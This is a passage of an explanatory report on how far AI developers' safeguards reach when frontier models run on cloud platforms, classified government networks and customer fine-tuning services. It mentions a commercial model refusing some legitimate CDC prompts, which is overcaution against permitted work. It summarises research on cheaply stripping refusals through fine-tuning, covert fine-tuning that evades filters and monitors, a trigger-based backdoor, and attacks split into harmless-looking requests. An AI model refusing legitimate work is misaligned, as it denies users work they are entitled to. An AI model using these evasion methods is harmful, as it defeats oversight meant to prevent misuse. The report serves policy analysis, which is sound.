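# Frontier AI models served through cloud platforms, governments and customer fine-tuning: how far developers' safeguards reach

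## Who runs the model and who can stop misuse

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as Anthropic's Claude or the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a company produces by training on text and other data. Software loads the weights onto specialised computers and uses them to turn a user's text (the prompt) into an answer. The company that trained the model, called the developer, often runs this software itself. But many businesses and agencies use the same models through a host, which is a company or agency that runs the model for users when the developer does not.

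The best-known hosts are the big cloud companies, whose marketplaces sell access to models from several developers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft first sold OpenAI's models through the Azure OpenAI Service and now offers them, along with Claude and others, in Microsoft Foundry. Google's Vertex AI is now the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which Anthropic calls Google Cloud Agent Platform.

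### Why customers go through a host

Administrative convenience explains much of the demand for models served through cloud platforms. A large company already has a cloud account with sign-in, billing and security rules in place. When Microsoft announced the general availability of Claude in Foundry, it argued that most corporate AI projects stall over procurement, governance, networking and data rather than the quality of the model. Microsoft was promoting its own product, but the claim is plausible. Customers also have a financial incentive, because spending on Claude in Foundry counts toward whatever sum they have already committed to spend on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*.

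Other customers care where their data goes and who handles it. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* recommends Bedrock to firms that must keep their data in a particular region. AWS adds that Bedrock falls under its compliance certifications, including FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5, which US agencies look for when they put sensitive unclassified data in a cloud. InfoQ (2026) discussed Anthropic's role as data processor in Foundry and the lack of a European processing zone for Claude. It quoted a Reddit comment from a practitioner who said a client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Claude through Foundry at all. This is only one comment, but it fits the way the vendors pitch their products.

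Some customers want zero data retention (ZDR), under which the operator does not store prompts and answers after processing a request. Verdict reported that Claude in Foundry offers this option for high-sensitivity work. Intelligence and defence agencies go further and run models on closed networks.

Protections that suit the general public can get in a professional's way. AWS warns public-sector customers that these protections cannot distinguish malicious intent from legitimate need, as when a police analyst reads through threats. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the access. Customers can have the model itself changed through a fine-tuning service. The customer uploads examples of prompts and desired answers, and the operator trains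 a modified copy on them without handing over the weights.

### The layers of protection

Developers and hosts combine several measures, called deployment safeguards, to protect a model in service. These measures operate in different places and have different requirements.

| Layer | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Training makes the model itself decline certain requests | Only the weights |
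| Real-time classifiers | Smaller models score a prompt or answer during processing and can block it | An operator who runs them beside the model and keeps them current |
| Offline monitoring | Software later searches stored prompts and answers for misuse, often across many requests or accounts | Stored text |
| Human review | A person reads stored or flagged text | Stored text and permission to open it |
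| Account enforcement | The operator warns, restricts or cuts off a customer | Control of the account |
| Usage policy | A contract forbids certain uses | Some way to learn of a breach, and the will to act on it |

Only trained refusals come with the model's weights automatically. A developer can also package real-time classifiers with the model. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* distinguishes filters that ship with Anthropic's models from Google's own classifier, which scans images in requests to detect child sexual abuse material. But a packaged classifier still runs on the host's machines and becomes outdated unless the host installs new versions. The usage policy also accompanies the model, but only as a written document.

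Offline monitoring exists because a single request often doesn't reveal misuse. Someone planning an attack can split the work into twenty questions, each harmless on its own. In *Covered Models*, its rules for its most capable models, Anthropic argues that some kinds of misuse can be detected only across many requests, so the safeguards need a window of stored text. Under the same rules, zero data retention removes this storage and the later searches and human review that depend on it, but the usage policy, real-time classifiers and account enforcement still apply.

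### One prompt by four routes

A request to find exploitable flaws in network software could come from a company's own security team or from an intruder. The prompt alone is not enough to tell them apart, so identifying misuse depends largely on who else can see the account and the rest of its traffic.

The most direct route to a model is the developer's own API (application programming interface), through which a customer's software sends prompts. Anthropic operates this route for Claude from end to end, as AWS's startup guide *Build AI agents that scale* acknowledges. Anthropic holds the weights, runs the classifiers, stores the text unless the customer has zero data retention, and can close the account. It knows who the customer is but may not know who typed a prompt, because a customer that builds a chatbot on Claude sends all its users' prompts through one account.

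When customers use a model through Amazon Bedrock, its developer, such as Anthropic, sees no prompts, answers or logs. AWS's *Data protection*, a page of the Bedrock manual, explains that the developer delivers the model and Amazon copies it, with the software that runs it, into an account that the Bedrock team owns and the developer cannot enter. AWS does the abuse detection, and what it keeps depends on the model. Under the November 2026 rules in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it stores the traffic that classifiers flag for OpenAI's proprietary models, and all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days in both cases. AWS staff may read flagged Claude traffic, but the developers get none of the stored text. When AWS suspects a violation, it emails the address on the customer's account, and it can suspend access if the customer does not answer or comply.

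According to InfoQ (2026), AWS announced on June 12, 2026 that Anthropic wanted two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, withdrawn from every Bedrock customer because of a US export-control directive. A developer can therefore ask for a whole model to be withdrawn, but to identify the one account behind a suspicious series of prompts, Anthropic depends on what AWS notices. Anthropic states that its enforcement systems apply to all traffic to its most capable models on every platform, but on Bedrock they can hardly work except through AWS.

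OpenAI's models on Azure follow the same pattern, with Microsoft in Amazon's place. Microsoft hosts the models, filters prompts and answers in real time, and selects samples for review when its software detects signs of abuse. AI systems review the samples by default. Microsoft employees also review some, but can open only text that the system has flagged or that is part of a suspicious pattern. OpenAI receives no prompts. Approved customers can turn off storage and human review, but automated checks may continue, and Microsoft can restrict the account if they find severe or repeated abuse.

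The cloud company that bills a customer for a model does not necessarily run it. According to Anthropic's technical guide *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates that service whether the computers belong to Anthropic or to Microsoft. If the customer chooses Azure's computers, text that Anthropic's safety systems flag stays on Azure for Anthropic to review, while classifier scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's own systems. Amazon sells a similar service alongside Bedrock. Amazon supplies its sign-in, access control and billing, and Anthropic runs everything else, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. Customers who buy Claude through Amazon can therefore have different companies monitoring for misuse, depending on which service they choose.

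On a classified network, the developer may have almost no role in running the model or stopping misuse. The US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude, since March 2025. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a dispute between the department and Anthropic, describes the arrangement. Anthropic gives the model to the department or its main contractor and has no further role in deployment. A monitoring tool records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the prompts or scores, alter the deployed model or shut it down. Changing the model requires installing a replacement, which the cloud providers and the department test first.

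The remaining safeguards are the training in the weights and a usage policy that the court called a purely contractual limit. The policy may not even prohibit the prompt about network software, because the department's version permitted offensive cyber operations as of January 2026. These facts come largely from Anthropic's declarations, and Anthropic had a strong incentive to show that it could not interfere. But the government produced nothing to rebut those declarations, even though it had justified its action against the company partly on the theory that Anthropic could tamper with deployed models.

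OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after the deal, describes a cloud-only deployment for classified work in which OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers, keeps security-cleared staff involved, and can terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms. This is the company's own account of a system it had not yet deployed. If it holds in practice, OpenAI keeps a real-time safeguard that Anthropic lacked. Government clouds for unclassified work fall somewhere in between. In Azure Government, Microsoft leaves content filtering on by default but enables only part of its abuse monitoring, and makes the customer responsible for detecting misuse.

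The last route is a fine-tuned copy of the model. On Azure, Microsoft trains the copy on the customer's examples and reserves it for that customer, who can use or delete it but never receives the weights. Microsoft screens the copy for harmful responses before use and logs only whether it is fit to deploy. After that, the same real-time filters and account controls apply as for the original model, and OpenAI sees neither the training examples nor the prompts. Amazon has had comparable checks. AWS said in the June 2026 version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that it might also run its classifiers on fine-tuned models, and that a fine-tuning job could fail if automated tests found answers that conflicted with the developer's policies, though the customer might still be charged. A developer that offers fine-tuning on its own systems holds the fine-tuned copy, the training examples and the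 customer's account.

Customer fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained refusals, deliberately or by accident, because it changes the weights that produce them. These refusals are the only safeguard that stays with the model wherever it runs. If fine-tuning weakens them in the copy that receives the network-software prompt, safeguards outside the model have to catch what it no longer refuses.

### What a safety framework promises

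Developers publish their commitments on these issues in safety frameworks, which link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was first released in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). The October 2024 version required stronger security for a model's weights, stronger deployment safeguards, or both, once the model reached certain capability thresholds. The deployment safeguards were mainly intended to keep models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

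At the same time, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for those safeguards that shows how much the layers depend on one another. Access controls would decide who got which protections. Real-time classifiers would score an answer as the model wrote it. Slower monitoring would follow, perhaps with a small model scanning everything and passing suspicious cases to a stronger one. When the monitoring or an outside researcher found a new jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards), staff would fix the vulnerability and retrain the classifiers on what they had learned.

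A host can interrupt the developer's process of detecting and fixing jailbreaks at two points. If the developer cannot see the traffic, it learns of a new jailbreak only when the host, a researcher or another outsider reports it. Once it has a patch, it needs the host to install it. The developer can still keep a promise about how it trains the model, but a promise to detect and respond to misuse is harder to keep because it covers work that another company's staff do on that company's machines, under contracts that outsiders mostly cannot read. Anthropic recognised at least part of this difficulty in its 2024 plan, which listed "cross-platform consistency" among the areas that still needed research.

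## Cloud platforms begin hosting frontier models, 2023–2024

Microsoft launched the Azure OpenAI Service in November 2021 and made it generally available on January 17, 2023. Amazon announced Bedrock in April 2023 and opened it that September, and by March 2024 Google was selling Claude through Vertex AI alongside its own models. All three hosts kept customers' prompts away from outside developers, but they differed in how much text they stored, who could read it, and what they told the developer.

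### Amazon Bedrock stores nothing

Amazon had settled Bedrock's basic design before the service opened. In a June 2023 conference talk, *Securely build generative AI apps & control data with Amazon Bedrock* (2023), two AWS employees explained to customers how Bedrock handles a request. Bedrock checks that the customer has permission, finds the account that holds the chosen developer's model, passes the prompt to the model over an encrypted connection and returns the answer. The developer cannot enter this account, which AWS then called a "model provider escrow account" and now calls a Model Deployment Account. Amazon keeps one for each developer in each region.

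The account holds the original model and any fine-tuned copies, which also keeps customers from obtaining the weights. It keeps no record of the prompts and answers that pass through it. In the 2023 design, Bedrock did store text in one place outside the account. Amazon saved encrypted copies of the prompts customers typed into its web console so that they could return to them, and customers could delete these copies.

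When Bedrock opened on September 28, 2023, AWS promised in *Amazon Bedrock Is Now Generally Available* (2023) that customer data would never go to outside developers. Amazon instead gave the monitoring tools to customers, who could track how many requests they made and how much text they sent, and keep a log of activity in their own accounts.

Amazon also ran its own checks. According to a copy of its abuse-detection page from about August 2024, AWS used classifiers to sort harmful prompts and answers by type, such as incitement to violence, and to give each a confidence level. It then looked for repeated behaviour in the scores. No employee read the text. AWS said it might share "anonymized" classifier metrics with developers, but not the prompts or answers. By June 2026 it had dropped the word "anonymized". In both versions, AWS said only that it "may" run the classifiers and share the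 metrics, so developers had no public assurance that it would do either. On the 2024 page, AWS promised to block a request outright only if it detected apparent child sexual abuse material in an image.

AWS could question or suspend a customer based on classifier scores, but it had no stored text it could use to check the customer's answer. A security firm and an intruder could both say they were testing their own network.

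According to the 2023 talk, Amazon planned to filter harmful content going into and out of Titan, its own family of models. For the other models on Bedrock, the speaker said, "those third-party model providers are responsible for how their models handle the situation", although those providers could not watch their models being used on the service.

### Azure OpenAI stores prompts for up to 30 days

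Microsoft vetted customers before they could use Azure OpenAI Service. They had to apply for access and describe what they intended to build, according to Microsoft's *General availability of Azure OpenAI Service expands access* (2023). In June 2023, customers still had to fill out a separate form to request GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model.

Microsoft also kept much more text than Amazon did. The June 23, 2023 version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* stated that Azure stored all prompts and answers for up to 30 days unless Microsoft had granted the customer an exemption. A week later, Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy* (2023) reported the same rule, along with review by Microsoft employees. Microsoft's September 4, 2024 version still included the storage rule.

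Microsoft later published a more detailed account of its abuse monitoring, which includes a change made in November 2024. The process has five steps:

1. Classifiers look for harmful text and images in prompts and answers, and rate how severe they are.
2. Software looks for patterns in the customer's use. It considers how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts count as a sign of intent.
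3. Microsoft reviews flagged text. In the 2023 rules, authorised employees did this. They needed a manager's approval for temporary access, worked on secured computers and retrieved individual requests by ID number. For services in the European Economic Area, the reviewers had to be there too. Since AI review became the default in November 2024, employees have taken cases where the model's confidence is too low or no automated review is available.
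4. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may not offer this chance in severe or recurring cases.
5. If the customer does not address the problem, or the abuse is severe or keeps recurring, Microsoft can suspend or terminate access.

Storing everything was of limited use for detecting misuse, because reviewers could read only the text that software had flagged. The search for patterns also relied heavily on the classifiers' scores, so reviewers might never see an attack split into harmless-looking questions. But when Azure's system did flag something, Microsoft could check the text itself, whereas AWS had only a score.

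### Modified abuse monitoring

Microsoft called turning off storage and human review "modified abuse monitoring". Under the June 2023 rules, it was intended for customers with sensitive, highly confidential or legally regulated data and a low likelihood of misuse or harmful answers. These customers might not want Microsoft to process their data for abuse detection, or might have no right to allow it.

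Few customers could apply. Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, an undated page from the period when every customer still had to register, restricted the option to "managed customers and partners working with Microsoft account teams", probably larger organisations that already had a relationship with Microsoft. They had to declare each planned use, accept further restrictions on those uses, and get Microsoft's approval. They could also apply for modified content filters, which are Azure's real-time safeguard. A customer could therefore have both weaker filters and no stored text.

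Once Microsoft approved an exemption, the customer could confirm in the Azure portal that storage was off. A setting called "ContentLogging" would read "false".

In November 2024 Microsoft introduced a partial substitute for human review. Its *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* describes new monitoring that uses language models to look for abuse without people reading the text. Microsoft warned that detection "may be less accurate" when it modified monitoring and no human review took place, but gave no error rates. In the same warning, it told customers to be ready to answer notices to avoid an interruption to their service, which suggests that it was thinking mainly of false alarms. But reviewers who can clear innocent customers can also recognise abuse, so removing human review probably increases missed abuse as well.

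Limiting the exemption to vetted customers was a sensible precaution, since Microsoft knew who they were and what they said they would do. But the exemption covered everything in the approved subscription, including prompts from people Microsoft had never vetted. Vetting therefore offers less protection if an intruder steals a customer's credentials or the customer runs a public chatbot.

### Google's rules for Vertex AI

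Google's early rules are less well documented. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* describes a process similar to Microsoft's, but the page is dated August 28, 2025, and the details may have been different in 2024. Under the 2025 rules, Google used classifiers to look for violations and could start logging a customer's prompts only if the classifiers found suspicious activity, whereas Azure had stored all prompts. Google kept the logs for up to 30 days in the region the customer had chosen. Authorised employees could read flagged prompts and contact the customer, and Google could suspend access if the problem continued.

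Many customers fell outside this logging. Google exempted those who paid by invoice, and others could ask to opt out. If large companies were more likely to pay by invoice, Google's exemption favoured much the same customers as Microsoft's. Unlike Microsoft, Google did not require invoiced customers to apply for the exemption or describe their use.

The process also applied only to Google's own language models. Google Cloud's data governance rules, as of October 2025, likewise described prompt logging "for Google models". Neither page provided for logging suspicious prompts to Claude. Anthropic could not see those prompts either, so if a customer misused Claude on Vertex AI, the customer may have been the only one with any text to examine. Google later introduced full logging for certain outside developers' models that it classes as "Advanced AI".

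### What a developer could learn about a suspicious customer

Anthropic's contracts for Claude gave it some information about customers and some power over them, even though it could not read their prompts. OpenAI's position on Azure appears to have been weaker.

| | Claude on Bedrock, September 2024 | OpenAI's models on Azure, June 2023 to September 2024 | Claude on Vertex AI, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
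| Prompts and answers | No access | No access | No access |
| Warning signs | Usage volume and notices of harmful content | Microsoft's public rules mention none | Usage volume |
| Customer's identity | Anthropic could ask the customer to verify it | Microsoft vetted applicants | Anthropic could ask the customer to verify it |
| Suspension | Anthropic could require it of AWS | Microsoft decided | Anthropic could require it of Google |

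Under the terms Anthropic (2024) set for Bedrock on September 17, if a customer sent prompts about breaking into networks, Anthropic might receive a notice that the customer had submitted harmful content. Anthropic could then ask the customer to verify its identity and explain its use of Claude, and the customer had to cooperate with reasonable requests. If Anthropic reasonably believed the customer had broken Anthropic's usage policy, it could require AWS to suspend the customer's access.

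Anthropic had difficulty forming that belief because it could not read the prompt behind the notice. It could not tell whether AWS's classifier had flagged an attacker or mistakenly flagged a security team's routine work. Usage volume was even less informative, because a successful product launch and an automated attack can both cause a sudden rise.

It is also unclear whether the notices identified the customer. AWS's page from about August 2024 described the metrics it might share as anonymized, but Anthropic's terms a month later referred to notices about a particular customer's usage. AWS may have sent two kinds of data, or removed names but kept an identifier that let AWS trace the account. If the notices did not identify the customer, Anthropic would have struggled to question or suspend them.

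Anthropic (2024) had set nearly identical terms for Vertex AI on March 19, but those terms gave only usage volume as an example of what it received. Anthropic may have had an advantage when customers signed up. According to a reply in *Privacy, Vertex and Claude 3*, a thread on Google's cloud forum, customers requesting Claude had to provide their Google account and project ID, and Google passed relevant details to Anthropic for approval. A forum reply is weaker evidence than a contract, but if this one was accurate, Anthropic could have turned away an applicant it recognised from earlier abuse. It would still have known little about what approved customers did next.

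Microsoft approved customers for OpenAI's models on Azure and policed their use. Its 2023 rules described the service as "fully controlled by Microsoft" and said that it did not interact with OpenAI's own services. Someone OpenAI had banned from its API could therefore apply to Microsoft. The public rules did not require either company to warn the other, though the two were close partners and may have done so privately.

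### Why the hosts kept developers out

In the 2023 talk, an AWS security specialist said that customers asked in every conversation what Amazon would do with their prompts and training data. Their concern about confidentiality was reasonable, because AWS used customers' data to improve some of its older machine-learning services unless they opted out. For Bedrock, AWS ruled this out. AWS was selling a product, but the promise had practical value because a company could fine-tune a model on its internal documents without showing the developer what it was working on.

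Regulation strengthened the case for keeping prompts from a model's developer, because giving the developer access would have added another company for customers and their regulators to check. AWS advertised Bedrock for workloads under the US health-privacy law HIPAA and for applications that had to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Google Cloud (2024) said that some industries could not make full use of generative AI until they controlled where their data was stored. It promised to process customer data only on the customer's instructions and to notify customers before any new subcontractor began handling it.

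Bedrock also sold models from competing developers. In November 2023 AWS (2023) listed AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and Stability AI alongside Amazon itself, and customers could switch between them by changing one setting in their software. If every developer had received the prompts sent to its models, a bank comparing five developers' models might have had to share its data with five companies. Amazon promised not to use the prompts to improve its own Titan models either. This made it a more credible neutral host, although it still competed with the developers whose models it ran.

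These arguments support withholding prompts from developers more strongly than they support storing nothing. Azure OpenAI offered only one outside developer's models in this period, so neutrality between competitors does not explain why Microsoft withheld prompts from OpenAI. Confidentiality is a better explanation. But Microsoft stored prompts for 30 days by default, exempted some customers who could not accept storage, and still attracted business customers. Amazon could probably have done the same. Its decision to store nothing gave customers a simpler promise but left its staff unable to investigate an alarm.

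Safety would have suffered most when someone spread misuse across several services. An attacker could use Claude through Bedrock for one part of a project and through Vertex AI for another. Amazon and Google would each see only part of the activity, and Anthropic could not read either part. Anthropic sold most of its models on these terms for years, and did not start requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models on every platform until June 2026. It is hard to estimate how much misuse the early arrangements missed, because a service that stores no prompts leaves very little evidence of it.

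## Fine-tuning services open and the first tests of them, 2023–2024

OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on August 22, 2023, according to Ars Technica's *You can now train ChatGPT on your own documents via API* (2023). By October, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) had shown that customers could use the service to remove most of the model's refusals for less than 20 cents. OpenAI could police this service because it ran the service itself. Anthropic could do much less to police fine-tuning on Bedrock, which began offering it for a Claude model the following year.

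### From uploaded examples to a private model

Customers mostly use fine-tuning to make a model behave consistently. OpenAI suggested training it to always answer in German, produce data in a fixed format or match a company's tone. Customers then no longer need to repeat those instructions in every prompt, and OpenAI reported that some early testers had shortened their prompts by up to 90%.

The customer prepares a file of examples. Each one typically contains background instructions (the system prompt), a user's message and the answer the model should give. For Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock, the file had to contain between 32 and 10,000 examples, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock*. The customer uploads the file and chooses a few settings, such as the number of passes through the examples (epochs).

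The operator may then screen the file. OpenAI ran customers' training data through its Moderation API, which classifies harmful text, and a second system based on GPT-4. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Azure checks the file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds material above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories.

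If the file passes, the operator trains a copy of the model on it. At OpenAI's 2023 prices, three rounds of training on a file of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost only $2.40.

Some operators also test the finished copy. Azure's software runs simulated conversations with it and blocks deployment if too many of its answers are harmful. Customers cannot change this limit, even if they have set up their own content filters. The operator then serves the copy to that customer alone. On Bedrock, the customer first had to buy reserved computing capacity for it.

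### Why more training weakens refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer and penalises harmful ones. This training makes a model more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer, but it does not necessarily erase the knowledge needed for the harmful answer.

Fine-tuning changes the weights again, for a different purpose. For each example, the software calculates the probability the model assigns to the customer's desired answer, and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability as a penalty. If the probability is 1%, the penalty is about 4.6. If a change in the weights raises the probability to 50%, the penalty falls to about 0.7. The software keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the total penalty across all the examples.

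This calculation does not reward refusing a dangerous request unless the training data includes refusals. A change that makes the model more compliant can therefore lower the penalty and make refusals less likely.

Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training probably makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model, which would explain why ten examples can outweigh the thousands or millions that developers use for that training. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) offered a similar explanation, in which safety training works like a wrapper around abilities that remain intact. On this view, the new examples only have to teach the model to comply, not teach it anything about malware or weapons. The experiments fit this explanation, but they measured only the models' answers, not what had changed in the weights.

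For harmless training data, Qi and colleagues proposed two other causes. New training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training a model to be more helpful may also work against its training to refuse, because a refusal is unhelpful to the person asking. Their results do not show which cause matters more.

### Ordinary customers can lose safeguards by accident

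Qi and colleagues tested this with Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on each for one epoch, then gave each resulting model 330 harmful requests across 11 categories of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only answers with the worst score as harmful.

The share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after training on Dolly. The researchers used the same system prompt before and after each round of training, so a change in prompt does not explain the increases. The increases were smaller in Llama 2, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download.

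Fine-tuning weakened refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more consistently than other refusals. In further tests on Llama 2, training settings that changed the weights in larger or less stable steps generally weakened refusals more, so an inexperienced customer could make the problem worse by choosing such settings.

Alpaca and Dolly cover a wide range of tasks, and a company that trains a model only to sort invoices might see a different effect. When Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on different harmless datasets, the effects varied widely. One set of 100 examples raised the share of harmful answers to 520 test requests from 0.8% to 71.2%, while a different set of 1,000 raised it only to 1.3%. The researchers added a prompt to the test requests, so we cannot infer from these rates what an ordinary customer's users would see. But the results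 suggest that a customer cannot judge the risk from the number of examples.

Screening the training data does little about accidental loss, because the data contain nothing harmful to find. Testing the finished model is more useful. An honest customer who learns that a chatbot has started helping with fraud will probably want to fix it. Azure's test could miss that particular problem, however, because its four categories do not include fraud or malware. (Researchers later found a stranger side effect, emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task made models behave badly in unrelated ones.)

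### Deliberate removal was cheap and hard to screen out

An attacker can choose the training data to do as much damage as possible. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. With 100 examples, the rate rose only to 91.8%. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the model had learned to comply with harmful requests in general.

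OpenAI's screening should have been able to stop this attack, but it flagged none of the 100 examples, even though the researchers' own GPT-4 judge gave all of them the worst possible score. OpenAI's public Moderation API flagged only 17% of the harmful instructions and 21% of the answers. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had set its filters leniently to avoid rejecting legitimate customers' data.

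The researchers also wrote ten training examples with no openly harmful content. None of the filters they tried, including the GPT-4 judge, flagged these examples, so stricter filters would not have been enough. After ten epochs of training on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 87.3% of the test requests.

GPT-4, the stronger model, was no more resistant. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, tested it in a project with OpenAI, before OpenAI sold GPT-4 fine-tuning to ordinary customers. They used 340 examples and estimated that repeating the whole process would cost less than $245, mostly for preparing the examples. The fine-tuning itself accounted for about $63, a guess based on the price difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

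The original GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 6.8% of 59 test prompts, and the fine-tuned copy did so for 94.9%. Human reviewers judged the answers and counted partly harmful ones as harmful, so these rates are not directly comparable with those of Qi and colleagues. The test was small, and the original model answered only a few prompts, some of which only arguably broke OpenAI's rules, but neither weakness could explain such a large increase.

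The attack also left the model's other abilities nearly intact. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, GPT-4's score fell from 82.0% to 81.3%. Keeping these abilities makes fine-tuning more attractive to an attacker than using a weaker model without refusals. Zhan and colleagues had generated their training answers with such a model, and GPT-4 kept its advantage over it after training on them. Of 16 more difficult requests, the fine-tuned model answered ten directly and the other six only after some preparatory conversation, which did not work on the original GPT-4.

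Pelrine and colleagues published their tests in December 2023, as part of a wider study of new features in OpenAI's GPT-4 services. By then OpenAI's screening rejected openly harmful datasets, including the one from Zhan and colleagues. The researchers still removed core safeguards with data containing as few as 15 harmful examples.

Filters outside the model might still have caught the harmful answers that all these attacks produced. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed how an attacker could evade those filters too. Each of their training examples looked innocent on its own, but together the examples taught GPT-4 to handle harmful requests in a form that the filters did not recognise. The fine-tuned model acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time. The method evaded dataset inspection, safety tests of the fine-tuned model, and classifiers that checked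 prompts and answers.

This is the most worrying of the early results, because the attack defeated several layers of protection at once. A reviewer who examines one item at a time may never see anything wrong, as with a hacking project split into harmless-looking questions. Halawi and colleagues doubted that anyone could secure this kind of fine-tuning against sophisticated attackers. But their attack took more skill than uploading ten harmful examples, so basic screening was still worth having against less skilled attackers.

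These studies mostly measured whether a model would comply with harmful requests, which is a poor guide to how much damage someone could do with its answers. Even with its refusals removed, GPT-3.5 Turbo was not very capable of helping criminals. But removing refusals becomes riskier as models become more capable, and the providers were extending fine-tuning to stronger models.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft did

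Qi's and Zhan's groups both told OpenAI about their findings. OpenAI responded to Zhan's group by filtering some harmful prompts out of training data, but the group's own examples still passed the filter when the researchers wrote up their results.

OpenAI later tested finished models too. One piece of evidence is *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on its user forum from 2025 or later, in which a customer complained that a model had failed OpenAI's safety tests after training on data that had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had issued an update to prevent this. The customer was apparently training a model to plan data analysis, which suggests that harmless models could fail the tests, though one thread can't show how often this happened.

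Microsoft put GPT-4 fine-tuning on Azure into public preview around May 2024, with checks on both the training data and the finished model. It said it wanted to stop "bad actors" from adapting powerful models for harmful purposes, and to catch accidents. When it extended the service to GPT-4o, it claimed that its guardrails ensured fine-tuned models were "not capable of generating harmful content".

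That claim was too strong. Halawi and colleagues had evaded the same kinds of check on GPT-4, though they did not test Azure's. Qi and colleagues had also trained a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that would probably pass a safety test run by anyone who did not know its secret trigger. It gave harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% when the requests included the trigger.

Azure's error messages have a similar weakness. They list the categories of harm that caused a job to fail and include instructions to fix the data and try again. Microsoft does not charge for the failed job. This is fair to honest customers, but it also gives attackers free feedback.

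An operator can also add its own examples of refusals to the customer's data during training. Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives the share of harmful answers in their best result for each dataset.

| Customer's training data | Original model | After fine-tuning | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 23.0% |
| 10 examples without openly harmful content | 0% | 87.3% | 13.0% |
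| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 19.7% |

The added refusals improved safety in every case but never restored it to its original level. They helped least with Alpaca, the dataset closest to what an ordinary customer might use. Adding more refusals did not reliably help either, as 1,000 did slightly worse than 500 with Alpaca.

### Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock

Anthropic opened Claude to fine-tuning later and more narrowly. In early 2024, AWS specialists began helping customers fine-tune Claude models on their own data. Amazon Bedrock then offered fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its family, in preview from July 10 and in general release from November 1, according to Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). AWS described Bedrock as the only fully managed service that offered fine-tuning of Claude.

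During the preview, customers had to request access through their AWS account team or a support ticket, so Amazon could turn away suspicious applicants. By the general release, AWS was showing customers how to start a fine-tuning job themselves from the Bedrock console. Offering only the smallest Claude model was probably a more lasting precaution, whether or not Anthropic intended it as one, because an attacker who removed its refusals would gain less than from a larger model.

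Anthropic said its fine-tuning technique preserved the Claude 3 family's "low risk of harmful outputs", but it did not explain the technique or publish safety results with the claim. In the same announcement, it reported that fine-tuning had raised Haiku's accuracy at moderating forum comments from 81.5% to 99.6%. Anthropic may have had good internal evidence on safety, but customers could not check it, and the studies of OpenAI's models gave them reason to ask for it.

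The moderation example also shows why training data is difficult to screen. A model needs examples of insults, threats and explicit content to learn to recognise them, so a filter that rejected all such material would block a useful safety tool. Screening has to account for what the customer is teaching the model to do with the text.

On Bedrock, only Amazon could inspect a customer's training data, because the data stayed in the customer's AWS environment. Anthropic could influence the training method and set the terms of use, but it could not inspect the data itself, even if a dataset was suspicious.

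It is unclear how much screening Amazon did in 2024. In its guide to the general release, AWS explained how to upload examples and try out the finished model but mentioned no safety check at either stage, though Amazon may have run checks that the guide left out. The June 2026 AWS rules mentioned automated tests of a fine-tuned model's answers but still described no screening of the training data. If Amazon tested only the finished model, a customer who had trained it to respond to a hidden trigger had a good chance of avoiding detection.

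## The first framework rules for third-party environments, 2023–2025

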